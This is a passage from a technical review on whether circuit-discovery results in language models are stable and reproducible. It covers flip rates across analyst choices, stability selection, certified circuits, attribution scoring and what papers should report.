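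Finding a different circuit in another run doesn't refute the claim that **this subset suffices**, because several subsets can suffice. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated part of their copying study with subject-verb agreement, using prompts in which a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from repeated samples had a Jaccard index of only 0.59, but in each of the five models, the circuits kept on average 90% to 94% of the full model's accuracy. Together, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions did about as well as a whole circuit.

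A circuit's failure on new prompts refutes a mechanistic claim, at least for those prompts. In the entity-binding test by Rai and colleagues, for example, the circuit for the first position did badly on prompts about the eighth. High overlap between circuits can't replace testing on new prompts. When Bayat Makou and colleagues cut EAP-IG's ranking to the same number of edges as ACDC's copying circuits, the resulting circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, so they would be insufficient even if every run returned the same edges.

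The claim that **editing a circuit's parts changes the behaviour** is about the full model, so researchers have to test it there. In the agreement study, removing only a circuit's edges from the full model reduced accuracy to at most 0.89%, even though different samples gave different circuits. This shows that disabling the edges destroys the behaviour, but not that a subtler edit would produce some other chosen behaviour.

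A claim that an edit changes a behaviour fails if the edit works only with the data used to design it. The sycophancy vectors in *CircuitSteer* came close to failing this way, since they lost most of their effect when the contrasting examples changed. The stronger claim that an edit changes only the target behaviour also needs a test on other tasks. Li and Subramani found that disabling another task's circuit of heads and blocks damaged performance on a task almost as much as disabling that task's own circuit.

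### Do different analysts reach the same claim?

Another approach, which Mahale used for IOI in GPT-2 small, is to turn each circuit into a claim and count how often the claims agree. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the system's general logic, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible accounts.

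Each analysis in the study combines seven choices, with every option taken from a published implementation. Mahale registered the plan and the decision thresholds before the main experiment and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome. The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven discovery objectives crashed in the software library's own code, which left 15,840. The paper's abstract gives 15,840 as the pre-registered number. In 8,279 of these combinations, no circuit met the performance threshold, so the other 7,561 produced a claim.

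The share of analyses that failed was 0.3% for comprehensiveness, which measures how much damage removing the circuit does, and 78% for sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the surviving analyses, compared with 25% of those planned.

A fixed computer program then converted each circuit into a statement for the people who oversee the system. At the medium level of detail, the statement gives the dominant layers (early, middle or late) and how widely the circuit spreads over the model's components (sparse, moderate or distributed). If $n_c$ of the N analyses produce claim c, the probability that two of them disagree is

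$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

What Mahale calls the flip rate was 73.2%, far above the 20% threshold for instability that Mahale had set in advance. With the nine claims that occurred, the highest possible rate was about 89%.

The circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.14, which doesn't by itself show that the claims conflict, but the list of claims does. The most common claim, made in 41.1% of analyses, was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit in early layers. The next most common, made in 28.5%, was that it depends on a sparse circuit in late layers. Even when Mahale dropped circuit size from the statement, 47.9% of analyses placed the circuit in early layers and 43.6% in late ones, and the flip rate was 57%.

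To see which choices matter most, Mahale recalculated the flip rate among pairs of analyses that made the same choice on one point:

| Choice held fixed | Planned options | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 7 | 70.2% |
| Performance threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
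| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

The choice of metric matters most, but analysts who agreed on it would still make conflicting claims more than half the time. Agreeing on the prompt variant or the seed would barely reduce the conflict.

New prompts could still change the claim often, despite the small effect in the table. Two analyses with the same seed can differ in every other choice, so their claims may conflict for other reasons. Suppose metric A points to early layers on one sample and late layers on another, while metric B does the reverse. Changing only the sample would always flip the claim, but fixing the sample wouldn't lower the flip rate at all. Isolating the effect of the prompts requires comparing analyses that differ only in the seed. The table therefore doesn't contradict the instability that Méloux and colleagues found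 under resampling.

### How circuit size changes the result

Circuit size depended on how many edges an analysis needed to meet its performance threshold and wasn't one of the seven choices. Most circuits were at the extremes, with a third having 10 edges and 27% having 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell from 73.2% to 27.5%, a bigger drop than from fixing any of the seven choices. Also dropping size from the statement gave a flip rate of 27.1% (confidence interval 25.5% to 28.6%), still above the 20% threshold.

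Fixing circuit size also reversed the comparison with random circuits. With all sizes pooled, claims from discovered circuits flipped more often than claims from random sets of edges of the same sizes (73.2% against 67.7%), but with size fixed, they flipped less often (27.5% against 42.3%).

| Edges in the circuit | Analyses | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
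| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The discovered circuits are more consistent than random edge sets only up to 200 edges. At 1,000 edges and above, a random set touches every head and block in the model, so the program always gives it the same label. Consistent labels at those sizes are therefore not evidence of a mechanism.

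The overall figure of 27% understates the instability for sparse circuits because it includes the 5,000-edge and 10,000-edge circuits, which all produce the same claim. Without them, the published counts imply a same-size flip rate of about 45%. Those large circuits must also account for 2,692 of the 3,107 analyses behind the most common claim, because no other claim for distributed circuits is common enough to include them. The term "early layers" is hard to interpret for a circuit with nearly a third of the model's edges, since it probably touches almost every layer.

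Circuit size may also explain why no single choice makes much difference. Mahale attributes 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale) to the interaction between ablation type and corrupted-prompt type. Fixing both might make the claims much more stable than fixing either one, but the table of flip rates only includes results for fixing one choice at a time.

### A rule for accepting claims

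Mahale proposes that a provider should file a claim only if enough defensible analyses support it. Let π* be the share of analyses that produce the commonest claim, and let α be the share of dissent that a regulator will tolerate. The claim passes if

$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The provider must list the permitted analyses with a source for each option, publish the program that turns circuits into claims, and report how many analyses failed to produce a circuit. For IOI, π* was 0.411, short of the 0.80 that even the loosest tolerance (α = 0.20) requires. Vaguer statements did better but still failed. The vaguest, meant for a person affected by the system's decision, had only two possible versions, and the more common one covered 73% of analyses.

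The rule's main advantage over a Jaccard cut-off is that it applies to the claim itself. Circuits with no edges in common can pass if they support the same claim, and a regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is right. However, the rule tolerates more disagreement than its threshold suggests. If 80% of analyses support one claim, two analysts chosen at random will disagree between 32% and 36% of the time. A claim with 85% support and a single rival has a flip rate of about 26%, so it would pass the rule at α = 0.20 but count as unstable under Mahale's own 20% threshold.

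The result also depends on which analyses go on the list. A provider could raise π* by including many near-duplicates of a favoured method, or by making the claim so vague that almost any circuit supports it. If failed analyses counted as disagreement, support for the most common IOI claim would fall from 41% to 20%. Mahale calls the measured flip rate a lower bound because the software lacks some defensible methods, but adding methods that agree with the most common claim would lower the rate.

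Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a claim is true. If most methods in use share a bias, the most common claim may be wrong and a less common one right. The rule can therefore show that a claim depends too much on the analyst to be filed, but a claim that passes still needs the tests described above.

### Are the conflicting circuits different mechanisms?

If the circuits were interchangeable versions of one mechanism, the conflicting claims might only reflect which version each analysis found. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. The two circuits in a pair were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but this was barely more agreement than their accuracies alone would produce (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means no more than that). Mahale concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues reached the opposite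 conclusion about their copying circuits, which worked nearly as well on one another's prompts as on their own.

A near-zero kappa is limited evidence of instability. The smallest circuits were right on about 51% of prompts, roughly the accuracy of guessing between the two names. Two circuits that choose names at random will have a kappa near zero, which shows only that neither can do the task. The largest circuits were right on about 95% of prompts, so their kappa depends on a small number of errors. It was still below 0.05, which suggests that the circuits fail on different prompts, but they agreed on 92% of prompts overall.

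The seed determined which prompts an analysis used, and the paper doesn't report whether Mahale scored all the circuits on one common set. If circuits with different seeds were scored on different prompts, their verdicts would refer to different examples, and kappa would be close to zero whatever the mechanisms were.

The copying study doesn't provide a clear contrast on this measure. Accuracy alone could account for most of the agreement between its circuits, so their kappa might also be low. The evidence that the circuits are interchangeable has to come from the transfer tests and the shared core.

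The two studies also varied different things:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copying random words | IOI |
| What changed | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Mostly the method, but also the prompts |
| Circuit sizes | Similar within each model | 10 to 10,000 edges |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 88–96% in the four larger models | About 51% to 95%, depending on size |

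Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their transfer test can detect two mechanisms when they exist, though the study has no such control for its pretrained models. They trained small transformers either to copy a token from the prompt or to recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six models, disabling the attention heads in the later layers damaged only copying, and disabling the MLP blocks there damaged only recall.

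Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's samples. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. So the transfer test can separate two very different routes in a small model, but it might miss two similar routes in a pretrained one.

Given the copying results, low overlap is weak evidence of different mechanisms when one method with fixed settings repeatedly finds circuits that work. We can't assume the same for circuits found with very different settings, especially when some of them can't do the task. Mahale's kappa doesn't prove that the IOI circuits are different mechanisms either. A better test would run only the accurate circuits, matched for size, on a common set of prompts that includes difficult cases.

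Mahale's flip rates don't depend on the answer to that question, since the filed statements conflict either way. But the rates come from one task in one small model, and Mahale doesn't predict whether they would be higher or lower in larger models. Mahale has registered a smaller version of the study on Pythia-160m, with replication criteria, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

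## What can be reported when the runs disagree?

When runs disagree, a researcher can report each component's inclusion frequency, the fraction of runs whose circuit contains it, instead of picking one circuit and discarding the rest. The researcher can compute these frequencies from the existing table of runs, and readers can use them to see which parts of the circuit they can rely on.

The simplest graded result has three groups: a core that nearly every run selects, a doubtful zone that only some runs select, and a remainder that runs rarely or never select. For the greater-than circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, cut-offs at 80% and 30% of runs give a core of four edges, a doubtful zone of 90 and a remainder of 32,397.

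A consensus circuit keeps only the components whose inclusion frequency, the share of runs that include them, is above a cut-off. It can't be much larger than the circuits it comes from, because the inclusion frequencies add up to the average circuit size. If the runs average 200 edges, at most 222 edges can have a frequency of 0.9 or more. But a consensus circuit can be far smaller and may not perform the task, so it needs its own faithfulness test. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges common to all five conditions copied the right word only 12% of the time.

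Requiring every run to agree is also a poor rule when there are many runs. An edge with a true inclusion frequency of 0.97 has a 54% chance of appearing in every run when there are 20 runs, but only a 5% chance when there are 100.

### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, gave a way to choose the cut-off so that few irrelevant components get past it. For circuits, the procedure is:

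1. Draw half the prompts at random, without replacement.
2. Run the discovery method on that half and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep the components whose inclusion frequency is at least τ.

(This τ has nothing to do with ACDC's threshold.) Let k be the average size of the half-sample circuits and V the number of irrelevant components that the procedure keeps. If τ is above 1/2, then under two assumptions the expected value of V satisfies

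$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\tau - 1} \cdot \frac{k^2}{p}$$

The second factor is the number of components that two random circuits of size k would share. The bound is 1.25 times this number for a cut-off of 0.9, and five times for a cut-off of 0.6. For GPT-2 small it gives:

| Candidates | k | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.75 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,491 edges | 100 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 32,491 edges | 200 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
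| 32,491 edges | 500 | 38 | 15 | 9.6 |
| 32,491 edges | 1,000 | 154 | 62 | 38 |
| 144 heads | 20 | 14 | 5.6 | 3.5 |

At a cut-off of 0.9, keeping no more than 161 edges per run limits the expected number of irrelevant edges to one. The bound is less useful for heads, since a consensus of at most 22 heads could include 3.5 irrelevant ones on average. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for analysing nucleotide sequences, warns that the bound can exceed the number of candidates when there are only about ten.

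To prove the bound, we split the prompts into two halves and run the method on each. Suppose the method has at most a k/p chance of selecting an irrelevant edge on either half. The halves share no prompts, so the chance that it selects the edge on both is at most (k/p)². If the method selects an edge on 90% of the half-samples, it must select it on both halves in at least 80% of the splits. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can far exceed its average, the probability of this for an irrelevant edge is at most (k/p)²/0.8. Summing over at most p irrelevant edges gives the bound.

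Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on bacterial data with 4,088 genes. They shuffled the measurements of all but six genes across the samples, which destroyed any real link between the shuffled genes and the outcome. Ordinary LASSO regression, tuned for prediction, selected 14 shuffled genes. The first four genes that stability selection picked out were all unshuffled, and a version that also randomised the regression picked out all six unshuffled genes before any shuffled one.

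### Do circuits meet the assumptions?

One assumption is that the method does no worse than random guessing, which seems safe. The other is that irrelevant components are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two of them would not change the probabilities of selection. Circuits probably violate this. In the Gemma-2-2B circuits described earlier, most of the selected components are MLP blocks, so an irrelevant block might have an 85% chance of selection even though k/p is only 10%. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the assumption is stronger than they would like, although the bound held up well in their tests on real data.

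Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, avoid assuming exchangeability by changing what the bound counts. They use both halves of each split and count the components that enter the consensus despite a low chance of selection in any one run. If "low" means at most k/p, then for 200-edge circuits and a cut-off of 0.9, the consensus contains on average at most 0.8% as many of these edges as a single half-sample circuit. This holds even for one split, whereas the original bound requires averaging over every possible half-sample, and even 15 prompts give 6,435 of them. Shah and Samworth also tighten the bound for cases where the share of splits in which both halves select an edge has a single-peaked distribution, as it did in their simulations. With 50 splits, this lowers the table's bound from 1.5 edges to about 0.5.

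This version suits circuits better because irrelevant edges are hard to define. Almost any edge in a trained network probably has some small effect, whereas a variable in a regression can have a true coefficient of exactly zero.

Neither version protects against a scoring method that makes the same mistake every time. If EAP overrates an edge on every prompt, the edge will be in nearly every circuit. This violates the original version's exchangeability assumption, and Shah and Samworth's version doesn't count the edge as an error. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) notes more generally that the method is only as good as the rankings it uses.

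The prompts also have to be independent. If a dataset contains several paraphrases of one sentence, some will land in each half, and the two circuits will agree partly for that reason. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) adds the condition that each run use only its own half-sample, even for tuning. Choosing k by looking at the whole dataset, or replacing ablated activations with averages over it, breaks this condition.

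Inclusion frequencies also hide whether an edge helps or hurts. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, and 9.1% of the edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. The researchers then filtered out edges whose confidence interval was not clearly on one side of a threshold. In all six combinations of model and task, this raised CPR, the benchmark score that rewards circuits for performing well. In four of the six it worsened CMD, which measures the distance from the full model's behaviour. (The filter is also laxer than it looks. The interval divides the standard deviation across bootstrap samples by √10, but that standard deviation already estimates the score's standard error, so the interval is about three times too narrow.)

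### Certified Circuits

Stability selection limits the errors that random sampling is likely to cause. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, consider the worst case instead: how many prompts could someone change, choosing them as unhelpfully as possible, without changing the circuit? Their procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each prompt independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
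2. Run the discovery method on the prompts that are left.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the runs select each component.
4. Certify a component as "in" if its inclusion frequency is above τ and as "out" if it is below 1 − τ. Otherwise abstain, which keeps the component out of the published circuit.

A statistical test checks that the counts did not pass these cut-offs by chance. Each certified decision then has a radius r, the number of edits it can withstand. One edit adds, deletes or replaces a single prompt.

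$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

The formula comes from counting the runs that never use the edited prompts. If someone replaces r prompts, a share $p_{\text{del}}^r$ of the runs delete all of them and return the same circuit as before. The edits can therefore change an inclusion frequency by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$. A component that starts above τ still appears in a majority of runs as long as τ minus this amount is at least 1/2, and solving for r gives the formula.

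For image models, Anani and colleagues use τ = 0.95 and a deletion rate of 0.6. The ratio of logarithms is then 1.17, so r is 1. One edit can lower an inclusion frequency of 0.95 to 0.55 at worst, which is still a majority, but two edits can lower it to 0.31.

The paper's theorem is that certified decisions stay the same after r edits, but the proof shows only that certified components keep their majority. A component whose frequency falls from 0.95 to 0.55 keeps its majority but no longer passes the cut-off, so anyone who repeated the procedure on the edited prompts would leave it out. An edit could also move a component from "abstain" to "in".

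The experiments on GPT-2 small used 100 prompts per task and deleted 95% or 99% of them, which gave radii from 8 to 59. The table compares the certified circuits with ordinary EAP-IG circuits, each at the size where it was most accurate. IOI-Hard has longer prompts than IOI, and the last three rows show results on prompts with distracting text.

| Test prompts | Edges kept, EAP-IG | Edges kept, certified | Accuracy, EAP-IG | Accuracy, certified |
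|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 30% | 12.9% | 100% | 100% |
| IOI-Hard | 20% | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Greater-than | 4% | 1.0% | 100% | 100% |
| IOI, distracting text | 80% | 48.7% | 99% | 100% |
| IOI-Hard, distracting text | 30% | 29.7% | 85% | 91% |
| Greater-than, distracting text | 4% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |

The certified greater-than circuit has about 325 edges instead of 1,300, with no loss of accuracy, but the certified IOI circuit still has about 4,200. Some of the advantage may come from tuning. Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of τ and deletion rate and reported the best for each row, while EAP-IG has no such settings.

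A deletion rate of 99% leaves an average of one prompt per run, and 37% of runs have none. If those runs returned an empty circuit, no edge could reach even the lowest cut-off, 0.85. The software must therefore handle them differently, and the guarantee depends on how it does so.

On photographs, certified circuits were more accurate than those from a plain majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, so the strict cut-off improves accuracy beyond what averaging achieves. Repeating the procedure with 40 random seeds gave circuits with a mean Jaccard index of 0.973. All 40 repeats used the same images, so this shows that 1,000 deletions are enough to produce consistent circuits for those images, but it isn't evidence about new ones.

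The guarantee covers only a limited number of edited examples, so it doesn't extend to rewording the whole dataset. Paraphrasing a dataset of 100 prompts makes 100 replacements. For the guarantee to cover that many, $p_{\text{del}}^{100}$ would have to be at least 1/2, even for a component that every run selects, and then at least half of the runs would have no prompts to work with. Testing whether a circuit survives paraphrasing therefore still requires paraphrased prompts.

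Many runs take little extra time if the method averages scores over prompts, as EAP and EAP-IG do, because one can store each prompt's scores once and then average a different subset for each run. For images, 1,000 runs took 2.4 times as long as one. This shortcut doesn't work for ACDC, which has to repeat its whole search for each run.

### Agreement across settings

*CIRCUS* prunes a graph of learned features for one fixed prompt several times, each time with a different combination of node and edge thresholds. Edges that survive every combination are "core", others that survive at least half are "contingent", and the rest are "noise".

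If the threshold combinations are nested, with each stricter than the last, the core is just the strictest circuit and the counting adds nothing. With three nested combinations, this happened on all 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B. *CIRCUS* therefore pairs strict node thresholds with lenient edge thresholds, and vice versa. With nine such combinations, the core matched one of the nine circuits on only 8 of the 50 prompts, and on none of the 20 prompts for Llama-3.2-1B.

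The nine circuits for Gemma-2-2B had a mean Jaccard index of 0.33, yet the core held 81% of the graph's total edge weight. Patching in the core's nodes from a prompt with a different answer moved the output towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes. But in a smaller test, an edge's inclusion frequency only weakly predicted the effect of disabling it (Spearman's correlation of 0.29).

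This approach gives no bound on false selections, because the thresholds are picked by hand rather than sampled at random. The labels also apply to only one prompt at a time, so a core edge, meaning one that doesn't depend on the analyst's thresholds, could still be missing from the graph for the next prompt.

### Better scores

Counting runs sorts out disagreement after it has happened. Wu and colleagues try to reduce it at the source with CEAP, their reweighted version of EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in N equal steps. Let $a_j$ be a number in the edge's activation after j steps, and let $g_j$ be the gradient there, meaning how sensitive the output measure is to that number. Then

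$$\text{EAP-IG} = \frac{a_N - a_0}{N} \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} g_j, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} g_j\,(a_{j+1} - a_j)$$

EAP-IG multiplies the activation's total movement by the average gradient, as if the activation moved equally far in every step. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the movement in that step. The difference can be large, as in this invented example:

| Step | Gradient | Movement of the activation |
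|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0 |

The activation moves by 1 in total and the average gradient is 1.05, so the EAP-IG score is 1.05. The CEAP score is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.10. The output becomes sensitive to this activation only after the activation has stopped moving, so the higher score is misleading.

Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance (the limit of the CEAP formula as its steps shrink to zero) ranks the branches by how much patching each one would change the output. EAP-IG can rank them incorrectly.

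The proof doesn't fully explain why CEAP's circuits overlap at least as much as EAP-IG's when the prompts are resampled. It covers the order of edges on one prompt, and a more accurate score doesn't necessarily vary less from prompt to prompt. Wu and colleagues think EAP-IG acts as a noisy approximation to CEAP, which is plausible.

### When a consensus is wrong

A consensus circuit makes sense if the runs are noisy estimates of one circuit. If the model uses a different circuit for each of two templates, the consensus can be a set of components that works for neither.

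Suppose the circuits for two templates have 200 edges each and share 40 of them. Of 100 runs, 60 use only the first template and 40 use only the second, and every run finds the right circuit for its template.

| Cut-off | Consensus circuit | Templates it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | The 40 shared edges | Neither |
| Between 40% and 60% | The first template's 200 edges | The first |
| Below 40% | All 360 edges | Both, as if they used one mechanism |

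Mixing templates within each run can hide the problem completely. If every run returns the kind of merged circuit described earlier, all of its edges have an inclusion frequency of 1, and its faithfulness may also look normal.

It is therefore best to look for groups among individual prompts before averaging across them. Rai and colleagues' method represents each prompt by the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of its total score, compresses these sets to 20 dimensions and then clusters the prompts. They tested it on GPT-2 small with a mix of three variants of IOI and three of sequence completion. The method found seven clusters, none of which contained prompts from both tasks.

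Variants of a single task are harder to separate. In the seven pairs of variants where the method did best, 100% of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. But Rai and colleagues had to set the number of clusters to the number of variants, because the automatic rule split these smaller datasets into too many clusters. A researcher with a new task wouldn't know the right number. Franco and colleagues found that what divides the groups differs between models, so guessing the groups from the prompt text is also risky.

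The clusters therefore still need the comparison with random groups described earlier. If the clusters' circuits fail on each other's prompts and the random groups' circuits don't, the paper should report a separate circuit for each cluster, with inclusion frequencies from runs within that cluster. It should also describe in words which prompts each circuit covers (for example, "prompts where the correct name comes first"), because there is no established way to assign a new prompt to a cluster.

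### What a paper should report

No single index suits every reader, so the most useful thing to publish is the table of runs itself. It takes up little space: 100 runs with 200 edges each make a list of 20,000 edges, and a score for each of GPT-2 small's edges in every run would take about 13 megabytes. A paper on a discovered circuit should give:

- the number of candidate components, p, with what counts as a component and how the graph is drawn
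- the prompts in each run, including the templates and the corrupted versions, and how the runs differ
- the discovery method and all its settings, including the rule that sets the circuit's size
- the components that each run selected, after any pruning
- every component's score in each run, with its sign, so that readers can cut the ranking at another k
- the same data for circuits from separate halves of the prompts and from at least one other task, as a ceiling and a floor
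- the faithfulness of each run's circuit, and of any consensus circuit, on new prompts
- the result of the search for clusters, even if it found none
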